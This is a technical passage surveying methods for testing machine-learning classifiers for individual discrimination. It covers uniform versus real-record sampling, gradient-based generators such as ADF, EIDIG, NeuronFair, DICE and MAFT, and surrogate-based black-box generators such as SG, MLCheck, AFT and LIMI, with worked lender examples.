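Udeshi and colleagues write that the uniform global search will find a discriminatory input with very high probability if one exists. Their example assumes that 1% of inputs are discriminatory, in which case 299 draws give a 95% chance of finding one. If a domain of one million inputs contained only one discriminatory pair, a 95% chance would take about 1.5 million draws, which is more than the number of inputs in the domain. A global search that finds nothing is evidence that the rate is low, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

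### Why yield is not a rate

The 70% figure is a yield, the share of a generator's own inputs that turned out to be discriminatory. It doesn't measure the share of the domain on which the model discriminates, which Udeshi and colleagues estimated separately by averaging over many batches of uniform draws. In their illustration, the average settled after 400 batches of 1,000. The table compares the two shares for all six models.

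| Model | Estimated discrimination rate | Yield of the fully-directed search | Yield divided by rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine designed to be fair | 3.86% | 70.3% | 18 |
| Support vector machine | 0.33% | 1.2% | 4 |
| Neural network | 0.39% | 2.9% | 7 |
| Random forest | 8.84% | 35.0% | 4 |
| Decision tree | 0.48% | 6.7% | 14 |
| Random forest and decision tree combined | 7.73% | 37.9% | 5 |

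The yield is always higher than the discrimination rate, by a factor of 4 to 18. Because this factor varies between models, yield is not a reliable way to rank them. For example, the support vector machine designed to be fair has twice the yield of the random forest but less than half its discrimination rate.

For example, the linear lender from the first section has a discrimination rate of 2.5%, but a search that spent nearly all its queries on one-unit steps from known discriminatory inputs would have a yield of about 70%. The yield therefore depends on the shape of the discriminatory region and on how the tester divides queries between the two phases. Taking more local steps around each hit can raise a generator's yield on the same model.

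In principle, a tester could correct for uneven sampling as pollsters do, by giving less weight to inputs that were more likely to be selected, but this requires knowing each input's chance of selection. In a search like Aequitas, that chance depends on every earlier step, and the algorithm does not calculate it. If the global search draws uniformly, the tester can instead estimate the discrimination rate as the share of its draws that reveal discrimination, leaving out everything the local search adds.

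### Uniform draws or real records

Even a sound estimate of the discrimination rate describes the input domain, where a 19-year-old with a doctorate and an 80-hour week may count as much as a typical applicant. The alternative is to sample from what software engineers call the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that a program will receive in use. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* that random tests support conclusions about a deployed program's reliability only if they follow that profile and the profile is accurate.

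A tester who wants to know how many actual applicants would get a different decision should draw real records, build the counterparts of each and count the records for which the decision changes. The sampling formulas still hold, but p is now the rate in the population that the records represent.

The two rates can be very different for the same model. The linear lender discriminates on 2.5% of its domain. A quarter of its applicants would be affected if they all had a debt of 6 and incomes spread evenly from 31 to 50, but none would be if they all had incomes above 130. The uniform rate also changes with the limits the tester chooses. Allowing incomes up to 400 instead of 200 would halve it to 1.25%, even though the lender's decisions would be the same.

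A low rate under uniform sampling is therefore weak evidence that discrimination is rare among real people. At a rate of 0.04%, the German Credit domain would contain about 3.5 million discriminatory inputs, which could include all 1,000 applicants in the dataset. Only a rate of exactly zero must also hold for every population within the domain, and sampling cannot prove that the rate is zero.

Tests on real records can miss discrimination against people unlike those in the dataset. Checking all 45,222 Census Income records with ten queries each takes about 450,000 queries and gives an exact count of the people affected in that dataset. If there were none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.007% on the rate in the population they came from, provided they were a random sample of it. But that population is the United States in 1994, so the result would be little evidence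 about a lender's applicants today, or about an unusual combination of attributes that no record contains. Uniform sampling can reach such combinations, so it is better for finding faults before the tester knows who will use the system.

Themis can also calculate the group or causal score for a population that the user specifies with a set of test cases or an operational profile. Galhotra and colleagues call this score apparent discrimination. Themis attaches no confidence level to it, because the score is only as reliable as the user's belief that the sample is representative. Galhotra and colleagues did not test this mode in their experiments.

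Yu and colleagues provide some evidence on how well results from uniform samples agree with results from real data. In each of 24 comparisons, they ran Themis on the fairest and least fair models that a separate tool had found, judged by prediction errors across groups. Themis gave the less fair model the higher group score in 20 comparisons. That is reasonable agreement for pairs chosen to differ as much as possible, but it doesn't show how well Themis would rank two similar models.

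Using real records as seeds can make a search more productive. In *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018), a search on credit data found 421 discriminatory cases when it started from training records and 310 when it started from random inputs. But once the generator changes a seed's income or working hours, the new input no longer belongs to the sample of real people. The 421 cases and their share of the inputs tried therefore don't measure how many borrowers the model would treat differently.

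## Searching with gradients and neuron activity

Aequitas learns by trial and error which attributes to change, and it applies the same learned probabilities to every input. With access to a neural network's internals, a tester can instead use the gradient to calculate how changing each attribute would affect the prediction for a particular input. The global search uses this information to choose changes that move the prediction, and the local search uses it to choose changes that barely affect it.

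### What a gradient tells the tester

The gradient of a model's output at a given input has one number per attribute, which is the rate at which the output rises as that attribute increases and the others stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a small network in which the first attribute reaches the output by two routes. The weights are 0.5 and 0.5 along one route and 1.0 and 0.2 along the other, so the rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.45. The same rule applies to larger networks, and backpropagation computes the rates for all attributes in one backward pass, which typically takes about as long as a prediction.

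The linear lender from the first section needs one more attribute to show how the generators work. Suppose each child adds 0.3 to the score when s is 1 and subtracts 0.3 when s is 0:

score = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt + 0.5 × s + 0.3 × (2s − 1) × children − 3.

The model converts the score into an approval probability, p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−score</sup>), and approves when p is above 0.5, meaning the score is above 0. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) multiplied by the weights in the score. A childless applicant with s = 0, an income of 30 and a debt of 6 scores −1.2, so p is 0.23. The gradient is 0.018 for income, −0.036 for debt and −0.053 for children. Another thousand dollars of income would raise p by about 1.8 percentage points.

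### Moving a pair towards the boundary

*White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder), a generator that adapts a technique from adversarial attacks. These attacks follow the gradient to find a small change that makes a network misclassify an input. An attack moves one input across the decision boundary, whereas ADF has to get an input and its counterpart onto opposite sides.

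1. Group the training records into clusters, usually four, and take seeds from each cluster in turn so that they come from different parts of the data.
2. Query the seed x and its counterparts. If the predicted classes differ, record x and go to the next seed.
3. Otherwise, pick the counterpart x′ whose output is furthest from that of x, by maximising |O(x′) − O(x)|, where O is the model's output for the class in question.
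4. Calculate the gradients g and g′ of the loss at x and x′. The loss J measures how far the output is from a given label y. If y is the class the model currently predicts, raising the loss moves an input towards the other class.
5. For each non-protected attribute a, set d<sub>a</sub> = sign(g<sub>a</sub>) if g<sub>a</sub> and g′<sub>a</sub> have the same sign, and d<sub>a</sub> = 0 otherwise. Replace x with clip(x + d), where clip moves any value outside its allowed range to the nearest limit.
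6. Return to step 2, for at most ten rounds.

With the childless applicant as the seed, the lender refuses both versions, so y is "refuse" and the loss is −ln(1 − p). Its gradient is p times the weights, which gives (0.023, −0.046, −0.069) for income, debt and children at s = 0, and (0.033, −0.066, 0.100) at s = 1. The signs agree for income and debt but not for children, so ADF raises income by one unit, lowers debt by one unit and leaves the number of children unchanged. The signs stay the same in the next two rounds.

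| Round | Income | Debt | Score at s = 0 | Score at s = 1 | Discriminatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 30 | 6 | −1.2 | −0.7 | No |
| 1 | 31 | 5 | −0.9 | −0.4 | No |
| 2 | 32 | 4 | −0.6 | −0.1 | No |
| 3 | 33 | 3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | Yes |

In the example, the sign rule works because it pushes both versions of the applicant in the same direction, and one reaches the cut-off before the other. The gap between their scores stays at exactly 0.5. Zhang and colleagues justify the rule differently, arguing that the difference between the two outputs is probably at a local minimum for attributes whose signs agree, so changing those attributes should widen it. However, equal signs do not imply a local minimum.

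Adding three children to the seed also produces a discriminatory pair, with scores of −2.1 and 0.2. Under the rule, the global search never tries this change, because it skips every attribute that moves the two versions' scores in opposite directions, even though the model treats the groups most differently through those attributes.

### Staying close to a hit

ADF's local search tries to keep each discriminatory pair on opposite sides of the boundary. It changes one non-protected attribute at a time by one unit, with an equal chance of going up or down. ADF chooses the attribute at random, favouring those with small gradients:

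probability of a = (1/(|g<sub>a</sub>| + |g′<sub>a</sub>|)) ÷ (the sum of the same quantity over all non-protected attributes).

At an income of 33 and a debt of 3, the formula gives income a probability of 55%, debt 27% and children 18%. Raising or lowering income by one keeps the pair discriminatory. Raising debt to 4 does not, because the scores become −0.5 and 0.0 and the lender refuses both. Adding a child would be the safest change, since it widens the gap between the scores from 0.5 to 1.1. Children still has the lowest probability because the formula measures how far each score moves, not whether the scores move apart.

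In Zhang and colleagues' example from Census Income, ADF had a 61% probability of choosing weekly working hours as the attribute to change and a 13% probability of choosing native country, leaving about a quarter for the other ten non-protected attributes. It lowered the hours from 41 to 40 and recorded another discriminatory input. ADF recalculates the probabilities at every step, but if they stayed near these values, most of the inputs found from this seed would describe the same person working slightly different hours.

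In the evaluation, ADF and Aequitas each used up to 1,000 seeds (600 for German Credit) and up to 1,000 local steps from each discriminatory input found in the global search. For a census model with gender as the protected attribute, ADF found 47,644 distinct discriminatory inputs, while Aequitas found 2,930. Across six combinations of dataset and protected attribute, ADF found 25 times as many on average, and 41% of the distinct inputs it generated were discriminatory, compared with 18% for Aequitas.

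Most of ADF's advantage over Aequitas on the census model came from the global phase, where ADF reached a discriminatory input from 334 seeds and Aequitas from 37, a ratio of nine. When both started local search from the same inputs, ADF found 321 discriminatory inputs per thousand steps and Aequitas found 189, a ratio of 1.7. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 15, close to the 16-fold difference in the totals. Each additional discriminatory input found in the global phase adds another thousand steps of local search, so this kind of test magnifies any improvement in the global phase.

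ADF found 25 times as many discriminatory inputs as Aequitas, but its advantage in repair was much smaller. Zhang and colleagues retrained each model with 5% of the discriminatory inputs that a generator had found, then estimated the discrimination rate by random sampling. The rate fell by an average of 57.2% with ADF's inputs and 45.1% with Aequitas's. One plausible reason the additional inputs did not help more is that many were near-duplicates.

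### Calculating fewer gradients

*Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (Zhang and Zhang, 2021) presented EIDIG, which keeps ADF's two phases but changes its use of gradients in three ways.

The first is to use the gradient of the output instead of the loss. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes with the output. In a two-class model, that rate is the same for every attribute, so it doesn't help choose which attribute to change, and leaving it out saves part of each backward pass.

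EIDIG also adds momentum to the global search. Instead of using only the latest gradient g<sub>t</sub>, it keeps a running total,

G<sub>t</sub> = 0.5 × G<sub>t−1</sub> + g<sub>t</sub>,

and takes the signs from G. A gradient from three rounds ago still counts for an eighth of its original size. This helps the search keep going when one gradient points in an unhelpful direction, for instance at a small dip in the output.

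The third change is in the local search, where EIDIG reuses the same attribute probabilities for five successful steps because the steps are so small that the gradients hardly change between them. Over a thousand steps, ADF calculates 2,000 gradients, two per step, while EIDIG calculates at most 400.

Zhang and Zhang report that EIDIG generates 19% more discriminatory inputs than the best earlier method and is 121% faster, or a little over twice the speed. In *MAFT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later found no statistically significant difference between the numbers of discriminatory inputs that ADF and EIDIG generated, although EIDIG was clearly faster.

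### Neurons that react to the protected attribute

A gradient can also become too small to use. It is the product of factors from each layer of the network, and the last factor is tiny when the prediction is very confident. In the lender, this factor is p(1 − p), which is 0.18 for the seed above but about 0.000000025 for a childless, debt-free applicant with s = 1 and an income of 200. The sign of this number is still informative, but in the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, p rounds to exactly 1 and the product to exactly 0, so ADF has no direction to move in. ReLU neurons cause the same problem because they output zero and pass back a gradient of zero whenever their input is negative.

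Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *NeuronFair*, tried to avoid this by calculating gradients from a hidden layer instead of the output, which leaves fewer layers to multiply through. To choose the layer, they measured how strongly each neuron k reacts to a change in the protected attribute over N records and their counterparts:

z<sub>k</sub> = (1/N) × Σ |f<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) − f<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>′)|,

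where f<sub>k</sub> is the neuron's activation, the number it passes on to the next layer. NeuronFair rescales these differences to lie between 0 and 1 and picks the layer that reacts most overall. Within that layer, it sets a threshold equal to the share of neurons above it and labels those neurons biased. For a census model with gender as the protected attribute, this procedure selected 24 of the 32 neurons in the second hidden layer.

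Both search phases then change the input to increase the activation difference in the biased neurons. NeuronFair also includes a random 5% of the layer's neurons, redrawing this random group every few steps so that different searches follow different paths. The rest of the method resembles EIDIG, including the momentum, but NeuronFair adds the pair's two gradients and follows the sign of the sum, so the two gradients need not have the same sign.

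On the census model, NeuronFair turned 864 of 1,000 inputs in the global phase into discriminatory ones, compared with 404 for EIDIG and 261 for ADF. It took 122 seconds to produce its first thousand discriminatory inputs, while EIDIG took 156 and ADF took 298. On COMPAS, it produced 11,232 discriminatory inputs, fewer than EIDIG (13,451) and ADF (12,335). That dataset was one-hot encoded, with a separate column of zeros and ones for each category, which resulted in 400 columns. Zheng and colleagues suspect that such sparse data weakens the gradients from the biased neurons.

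They also attribute NeuronFair's advantage to coverage. Its discriminatory inputs activated all 24 biased neurons, while EIDIG's activated 18 and ADF's 15. This is weak evidence that NeuronFair found kinds of discrimination the others missed, because it is designed to excite those neurons. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's discrimination, which is better evidence that they matter.

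### Measuring dependence in bits

ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair all record whether the decision changes, but not how strongly it depends on the protected attributes. Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced DICE, which measures this dependence in bits. For one set of non-protected attributes, DICE runs all m combinations of protected values through the model and groups outputs that differ by no more than a tolerance, 0.025 in the experiments. If this produces k groups of sizes n<sub>1</sub>, …, n<sub>k</sub>, the two versions of the measure, which the paper calls quantitative individual discrimination or QID, are

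- min-entropy version: log<sub>2</sub> k
- Shannon version: log<sub>2</sub> m − Σ (n<sub>i</sub>/m) × log<sub>2</sub> n<sub>i</sub>.

The paper's example has 16 combinations of sex, race and age. Both versions are zero if all 16 outputs fall in one group and 4 bits if each output is in its own group. Four groups of four give 2 bits on either version. Groups of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 1.875 bits on the Shannon version but 2.3 on the min-entropy version, so a person with these uneven groups counts as a worse case than one with four equal groups only on the min-entropy version. DICE uses min-entropy in its search because Monjezi and colleagues consider the uneven pattern subtler and more serious.

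The measure also helps guide the search because the number of groups can increase gradually, whereas a test of whether the class changed gives the same result almost everywhere. In each global round, DICE takes two members of the largest group, calculates their gradients and changes the attributes on which the gradients agree, aiming to split the group. When the number of groups or the distance between them grows, it starts a local search with a standard optimiser.

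DICE produced 230,593 test cases in an hour on a census model with 90 combinations of age, race and sex. The reported dependence was 4.05 bits out of a maximum of 5.3 set by the tolerance. Only about six cases reached the highest level, so a developer could examine those first.

However, the number of bits does not always match whether the decision changes. Outputs of 0.60 and 0.90 fall in separate groups and count as one bit, although the lender approves both applicants. The lender would refuse an applicant at 0.49 and approve one at 0.51, but these outputs share a group and count as zero bits. A score of zero therefore does not rule out discrimination when the tolerance is in use. The first mismatch may affect results in practice. *Performance of GRFT across Vanilla and Repaired Models*, a set of notes on a later generator, suggests that DICE did poorly on COMPAS and LSAC because its starting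 points had high QID without being discriminatory.

DICE can also trace the dependence to individual neurons. It forces each neuron in the most sensitive layer on or off and measures how the number of groups changes. Switching off one neuron in the second layer of the census model reduced the average number of groups from 22.7 to 18.2 and accuracy from 88% to 85%.

Monjezi and colleagues also ran the older generators with the same time limit, which changes the comparison considerably. The table shows results for census models of similar design, with sex as the protected attribute.

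| Study and allowance | Aequitas | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 1,000 seeds | 2,930 | 47,644 | – | – | – |
| Zheng and colleagues, 1,000 seeds | 1,995 | 33,365 | 57,386 | 122,370 | – |
| Monjezi and colleagues, 15 minutes | 10,400 | 18,200 | – | 21,600 | 79,000 |

With equal numbers of seeds, ADF found 16 or 17 times as many discriminatory inputs as Aequitas, but with equal time it found less than twice as many. NeuronFair's lead over ADF also shrank from nearly fourfold to 19%, and it found more than ADF in only 7 of the 21 combinations of dataset and protected attribute and fewer in 12. DICE found the most in every combination but took the longest to find its first, averaging 1.5 seconds against 0.03 for Aequitas. Each paper's generator did best in that paper's own tests, so the reruns of older tools are more informative than the multiples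 each paper reports for its own generator.

*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) uses the name QID for a different quantity. The tool is an extension for the code editor VS Code that checks a dataset before the developer has trained a model. It trains its own small network on the data, then searches that network using gradients and reports the results about 12 seconds after training ends. The results describe this small network, and Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari caution that a production model may behave differently.

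FairLint-DL averages the predicted probabilities over all protected combinations and takes the entropy of that average, −Σ P̄ log<sub>2</sub> P̄, where the sum runs over the two classes. Entropy is high whenever the average is near 0.5, so a model that gave everyone a 50% chance regardless of sex or race would score 1 bit, the maximum. FairLint-DL counts an input as discriminatory above 0.1 bits, which includes any input with an average probability between about 1.3% and 98.7%.

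The two versions of the childless applicant from earlier have approval probabilities of 0.23 and 0.33, so the lender refuses both. Their average, 0.28, still has an entropy of 0.86 bits. Subtracting the average entropy of the two separate predictions would isolate the effect of the protected attribute, which is 0.009 bits here.

The tool labels 96% of sampled people in Census Income and 100% in German Credit as discriminatory. Its formula does not support Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari's conclusion from the census figure that the model changes its prediction for nearly everyone. For German Credit, the lowest predicted probability across combinations of protected attributes was on average 94% of the highest, so these attributes had little effect. The network was right only 68.5% of the time, and its uncertainty probably explains most of the high score.

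### Estimating the gradient from queries

An outside auditor usually cannot run backpropagation on the model. MAFT, the generator from Wang and colleagues, avoids this by changing each attribute slightly and observing how the predicted probability f responds:

estimated gradient for attribute i = (f(x + h × e<sub>i</sub>) − f(x)) / h,

where e<sub>i</sub> is 1 for attribute i and 0 for the rest, and h is the step size. MAFT then follows EIDIG's procedure with these estimates in place of true gradients.

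For the childless applicant with s = 0 and a step of 1, the estimates are 0.018 for income, −0.034 for debt and −0.049 for children. The true values are 0.018, −0.036 and −0.053. The global search uses only the signs, which are all correct.

Wang and colleagues tried step sizes from 10<sup>−10</sup> to 10. With steps of a millionth or less, MAFT did worse than ADF because the change in the output was lost to rounding. Results levelled off above 10<sup>−5</sup>, and they recommend a step of 1, which is also the smallest change the search can make to an attribute stored as a whole number. With that step, the estimate is the actual effect of the next possible move, which may be more useful to the search than an exact derivative.

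Estimating gradients takes extra queries. One gradient for n attributes takes n + 1 predictions, and each global round needs two gradients. For the paper's census data, with 12 attributes and gender as the protected one, a global round takes 26 predictions for the gradients and 2 to check the pair. With the 137 attributes of a medical survey dataset, the gradients alone take 276. A local search step takes fewer queries on average than a global round because the search re-estimates the gradients only after five successful steps. On the census data, it uses 36 queries per five steps, or about seven per step, compared with two for a step that uses no gradient.

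At these rates, a run in which all 1,000 seeds led to a full local search would use about seven million queries. MAFT sends all the altered copies of an input to the model in one batch, which saves a lot of time but doesn't reduce the number of predictions. Batching therefore doesn't lower costs for an auditor who pays per prediction, or help one who faces a limit on predictions.

Wang and colleagues compared MAFT with other generators on 14 combinations of dataset and protected attribute.

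| Compared with | Access | Discriminatory inputs found by MAFT | Speed of MAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADF | White-box | 8% more | 71% higher |
| EIDIG | White-box | 6% more | 16% lower |
| Aequitas | Black-box | About 15 times as many | 28% lower |

MAFT's numbers did not differ significantly from those of ADF and EIDIG, so estimated gradients probably work about as well as true ones on these networks. MAFT was also far faster than SG, a black-box generator that searches a simpler copy of the model. But the paper reports speed by time, not by number of queries, and a per-query comparison with Aequitas would be less favourable to MAFT than the 15-fold difference.

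MAFT also needs the model's probabilities. If the model returns only "approve" or "refuse", changing any one of the childless applicant's attributes by one unit leaves the answer the same, so every estimated gradient is zero. Wang and colleagues suggest treating the predicted class as a probability of 1 when nothing better is available, but call this a coarse solution.

### Where gradient search fails

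Even a correct gradient can lead the search past a discriminatory input, because attributes move in whole units. For example, suppose the effect of s in the lender is reduced from 0.5 to 0.1, and the search starts from a childless applicant with an income of 31 and a debt of 6. After three rounds, income is 34, debt is 3 and the scores are −0.2 and −0.1. The next round gives 0.1 and 0.2. Both versions of the applicant are now past the cut-off, so the gradient sends them back, and the search alternates between these two points until its rounds run out. It misses the applicant with an income of 36 and a debt of 3, who would be discriminatory, with scores of 0.0 and 0.1. When a model discriminates weakly, its discriminatory inputs lie in a narrow strip like this, so the search is most likely to miss the cases that are already hardest to find. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that large steps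 can skip discriminatory inputs, and add that very small ones make the global search ineffective.

Changing a feature by whole units also requires its values to have a meaningful order. Increasing working hours from 40 to 41 is a small change, but moving from one job or country code to the next may not be if the codes are arbitrary. In the Census Income example from the first section, the seed's native country code was 100, which stood for a missing value. The gradient step lowered it to 99, and clipping then lowered it to 39, the highest valid code. The resulting row was discriminatory, but one of its five changes was a jump of 61 codes instead of the gradient step of one. With one-hot encoding, clipping each column separately can keep every value between 0 and 1 and still leave someone with two jobs or none.

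Clipping ensures only that each value is allowed on its own, so the combination of values may still be unrealistic. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that white-box generators often fail to produce natural inputs for discrimination testing.

ADF's global search also limits coverage because it stops at the first discriminatory input it finds from each seed, so 1,000 seeds provide at most 1,000 starting points for the local search. Each seed moves towards a nearby part of the boundary, and many may reach the same part. Clustering the seeds spreads out the starting points but doesn't prevent the searches from converging. In the lender example, ten rounds of changes to income and debt can shift the score by at most 3, so the search can't reach the cut-off from an applicant whose score is further away than that.

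The most basic limitation of gradient-based search is that it cannot test decision trees or ensembles of them, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which are widely used on tabular data. A tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. Suppose a tree approves applicants with incomes above 40, or above 38 if s is 1. Inputs with incomes of 39 and 40 are then discriminatory, but at an income of 30 the gradient is zero, so ADF cannot choose a direction. Its local search also fails, because the formula for the attribute probabilities divides by zero. *Latent Imitator* (2023), a paper on a black-box generator, also states that methods that depend on gradients cannot test traditional models.

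MAFT estimates the gradient instead of computing it, but it has a similar problem. At an income of 30, a one-unit change doesn't alter this tree's output, so the estimated gradient is also zero. Wang and colleagues say MAFT should in theory apply to any model that is differentiable almost everywhere. A decision tree meets that condition, but its zero gradients give the search no direction. A large ensemble adds up many small jumps at different thresholds, so one-unit changes would alter its probabilities more often, and a larger step might help further. Wang and colleagues tested only fully connected neural networks, so their results don't show how well MAFT would work on the tree ensembles that many lenders use.

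## Searching through a simpler copy of the model

Decision trees and tree ensembles give a gradient search no direction, and some models return only a class to an outside auditor. A surrogate model gets around both problems. It is a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, that the tester trains to imitate the one under test and then searches in its place. The procedure has four steps:

1. Query the real model on a set of inputs and record its answers.
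2. Train the surrogate on those inputs and answers.
3. Search the surrogate for inputs that it treats differently from their counterparts. These are only candidates.
4. Query the real model on each candidate and its counterparts, and keep the candidate only if the real decision changes.

The third step costs no queries, and a small tree has so few parts that a program can examine all of them.

### Reversing one condition at a time

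SG (Symbolic Generation) builds a new surrogate around each input it examines. Aggarwal, Lohia and colleagues presented it in *Black box fairness testing of machine learning models* (2019), after an earlier version in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*. The idea comes from dynamic symbolic execution, a method of testing ordinary programs. A tool runs the program, records the conditions the run passed through, such as x + y > 0, and reverses one of them. A constraint solver then finds an input that satisfies the changed set of conditions and so takes a different path through the code.

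A neural network has no readable list of conditions, so SG builds one using LIME, a tool for explaining single predictions. LIME alters an input many times, queries the model on each altered version and fits a simple model to the outputs. SG uses a decision tree as the simple model. The path that the input follows through the tree becomes the list of conditions, each with a confidence that indicates how much the condition matters to the prediction.

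SG has two kinds of search, and neither reverses a condition on a protected attribute. The undirected search reverses each condition in turn, keeping the ones above it on the path and dropping the ones below. It stops at the first condition with confidence under 0.3. The directed search starts from a discriminatory input, reverses one condition with confidence under 0.2, and keeps the rest of the path. Since that condition hardly matters, the new input and its counterpart should still get different answers.

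The linear lender from the first section approves when 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt + 0.5 × s − 3 is above 0. Suppose SG starts from an applicant with s = 0, an income of 30 and a debt of 6. The local tree gives the path "income ≤ 37" (confidence 0.8), then "debt > 2" (0.4), then "refuse". A new local tree around the first discriminatory input gives the path "income ≤ 40" (0.7), then "income > 34" (0.5), then "debt > 5" (0.1), then "refuse".

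| Search | Conditions sent to the solver | Applicant returned | Scores at s = 0 and s = 1 | Discriminatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | – | Income 30, debt 6 | −1.2, −0.7 | No |
| Undirected, first condition reversed | Income > 37 | Income 38, debt 6 | −0.4, 0.1 | Yes |
| Undirected, second condition reversed | Income ≤ 37, debt ≤ 2 | Income 20, debt 1 | −1.2, −0.7 | No |
| Directed, from income 38 and debt 6 | 34 < income ≤ 40, debt ≤ 5 | Income 36, debt 5 | −0.4, 0.1 | Yes |

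The first reversal raises income by 8,000 dollars in one step. Jumps like this can cross the flat stretches of a decision tree, where a gradient search gets stuck. But the solver may return any applicant who meets the conditions. The condition "income > 37" also allows an income of 150, and the lender approves both versions at that income.

In the 2018 tests, an average of 30.3% of SG's test cases were discriminatory, compared with 6.4% for Themis, across 12 combinations of dataset and protected attribute with up to 1,000 cases each. Of SG's 3,638 discriminatory inputs, 3,575 came from the directed search, which looks near inputs already found. Another 59 came from the seeds, and 4 came from the undirected search, which is meant to reach new regions.

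One reason is that SG gives the undirected search the lowest priority. When Aggarwal and colleagues switched off the directed search and put the undirected one first, the undirected search did well on car rental data, finding 179 discriminatory inputs in 228 test cases. On German Credit, with age as the protected attribute, it found 18 in 999, while Themis had found 90 in 999 by random sampling. On two other datasets it generated only 4 and 7 test cases, because few conditions passed the confidence threshold.

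SG is also slow. In their later study of tree ensembles, Zhao and colleagues gave each tool an hour per model. In five of the seven tests where any discriminatory inputs existed, SG found fewer than Themis. On COMPAS with gender as the protected attribute, it found 113, compared with 1,678 for Themis. The local explanations are probably the main cause, since SG samples 2,000 altered inputs for each one by default. An auditor limited to 50,000 queries could generate 25 explanations.

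### Solving for both members of the pair

SG uses the solver to find one applicant and then checks whether the counterpart gets a different answer, whereas verification-based testing uses the solver to find a pair that gets different answers. Sharma and Wehrheim introduced this approach in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) to check, for example, whether a higher income could ever lead to a smaller loan. *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) extended it to discrimination.

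MLCheck trains one surrogate for the whole model, using the model's predictions for randomly chosen inputs. The surrogate is either a decision tree or a small neural network, which by default has two hidden layers of ten neurons. MLCheck translates the surrogate into a logical formula twice, once for each member of the pair, and adds the three conditions from the definition of a discriminatory input. The solver, Z3, either returns a pair that meets these conditions or establishes that the surrogate has none. To find more pairs, MLCheck adds constraints that rule out the pairs already found.

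Suppose a tree trained on the lender's decisions learns only two rules: approve incomes above 42 if s = 0, and approve incomes above 37 if s = 1. The formula then has a solution for every income from 38 to 42, at any debt. Z3 might return an income of 40 and a debt of 6, which the lender's real scores of −0.2 and 0.3 confirm. It might also return the same income with a debt of 20, for which the real scores are −3.0 and −2.5. MLCheck discards this false alarm but adds it to the training data with the lender's real decision. After several false alarms, it retrains the tree.

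Sharma and colleagues tested six models on each of two datasets, Census Income and German Credit, with gender as the protected attribute and up to 1,000 samples per run. Aequitas and SG could not run on one of the models, which left ten combinations of model and dataset to compare. One of the two versions of MLCheck found the most discriminatory pairs in eight of them. SG found the most in the other two, a decision tree on the census data (225 against 214) and a random forest on German Credit (251 against 155).

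Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2024), in *Approximation-guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis*, presented AFT, which also trains decision trees on the model's answers but generates its test cases by sampling paths through them. A tree can treat an input and its counterpart differently only if the two follow paths to leaves with different classes. The two-rule tree shows how a pair of paths yields candidates:

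1. Take a path that ends in refusal: s = 0, income ≤ 42.
2. Take a path that ends in approval: s = 1, income > 37.
3. Intersect their conditions on the non-protected attributes, which gives 37 < income ≤ 42. If nothing satisfies both sets of conditions, this pair of paths yields no candidates.
4. Draw values from the overlap, fill in each value of s, and query the real model on both versions.

With debts from 0 to 49, this one pair of paths supplies 250 combinations of income and debt to test.

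The code repository, toda-lab's *AFT*, contains twelve models for the evaluation: a logistic regression, random forest, decision tree and neural network for each of Census Income, German Credit and Bank Marketing. By default, each one-hour test runs 30 times. Zhao and colleagues report that AFT was 3.42 times as efficient as ExpGA, a generator that uses a genetic algorithm, but its discriminatory inputs were only 1.16 times as diverse, so most of the gain came from finding more inputs. In the later study of tree ensembles, AFT found an average of 41,219 discriminatory inputs per hour, compared with 7,989 for ExpGA, 771 for Themis and 294 for SG.

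### Generating realistic candidates

A solver or a path sampler will propose any combination of values that fits its conditions. In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues built a generator called LIMI to produce candidates that look like real people.

LIMI starts with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks that train against each other. One turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into a row of data. The other tries to tell these rows from real records, and the first improves until the difference is hard to spot. Training on each dataset took 13 minutes on average. LIMI then builds its surrogate in the space of latent vectors:

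1. Draw a million random latent vectors, turn each into a row and query the model on it.
2. Keep the rows that the model classifies with a confidence of at least 0.7, and resample them to get 50,000 of each class.
3. Fit a flat boundary, w·z + b = 0, that separates the latent vectors of the two classes.
4. Move each random vector z straight onto this boundary, to a point z₀.
5. Add two more points, one on either side, at a distance λ = 0.3 from z₀.
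6. Turn the three points into rows and check them on the real model one at a time, stopping at the first that is discriminatory.

In two dimensions, for example, let the boundary be 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ − 1 = 0, whose weight vector already has length 1. The vector (2, 1) gives 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1, so it lies 1 unit from the boundary. Subtracting 1 × (0.6, 0.8) moves it onto the boundary at (1.4, 0.2). The two neighbours are (1.58, 0.44) and (1.22, −0.04).

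Step 5 probes both sides of the flat boundary because it can only approximate the real decision boundary, which is curved. This doubled the number of discriminatory inputs found across seven tests on neural networks. Even without this step, searching with the fitted boundary found an average of 56,637 discriminatory inputs on Census Income, compared with 8,418 for a randomly placed boundary.

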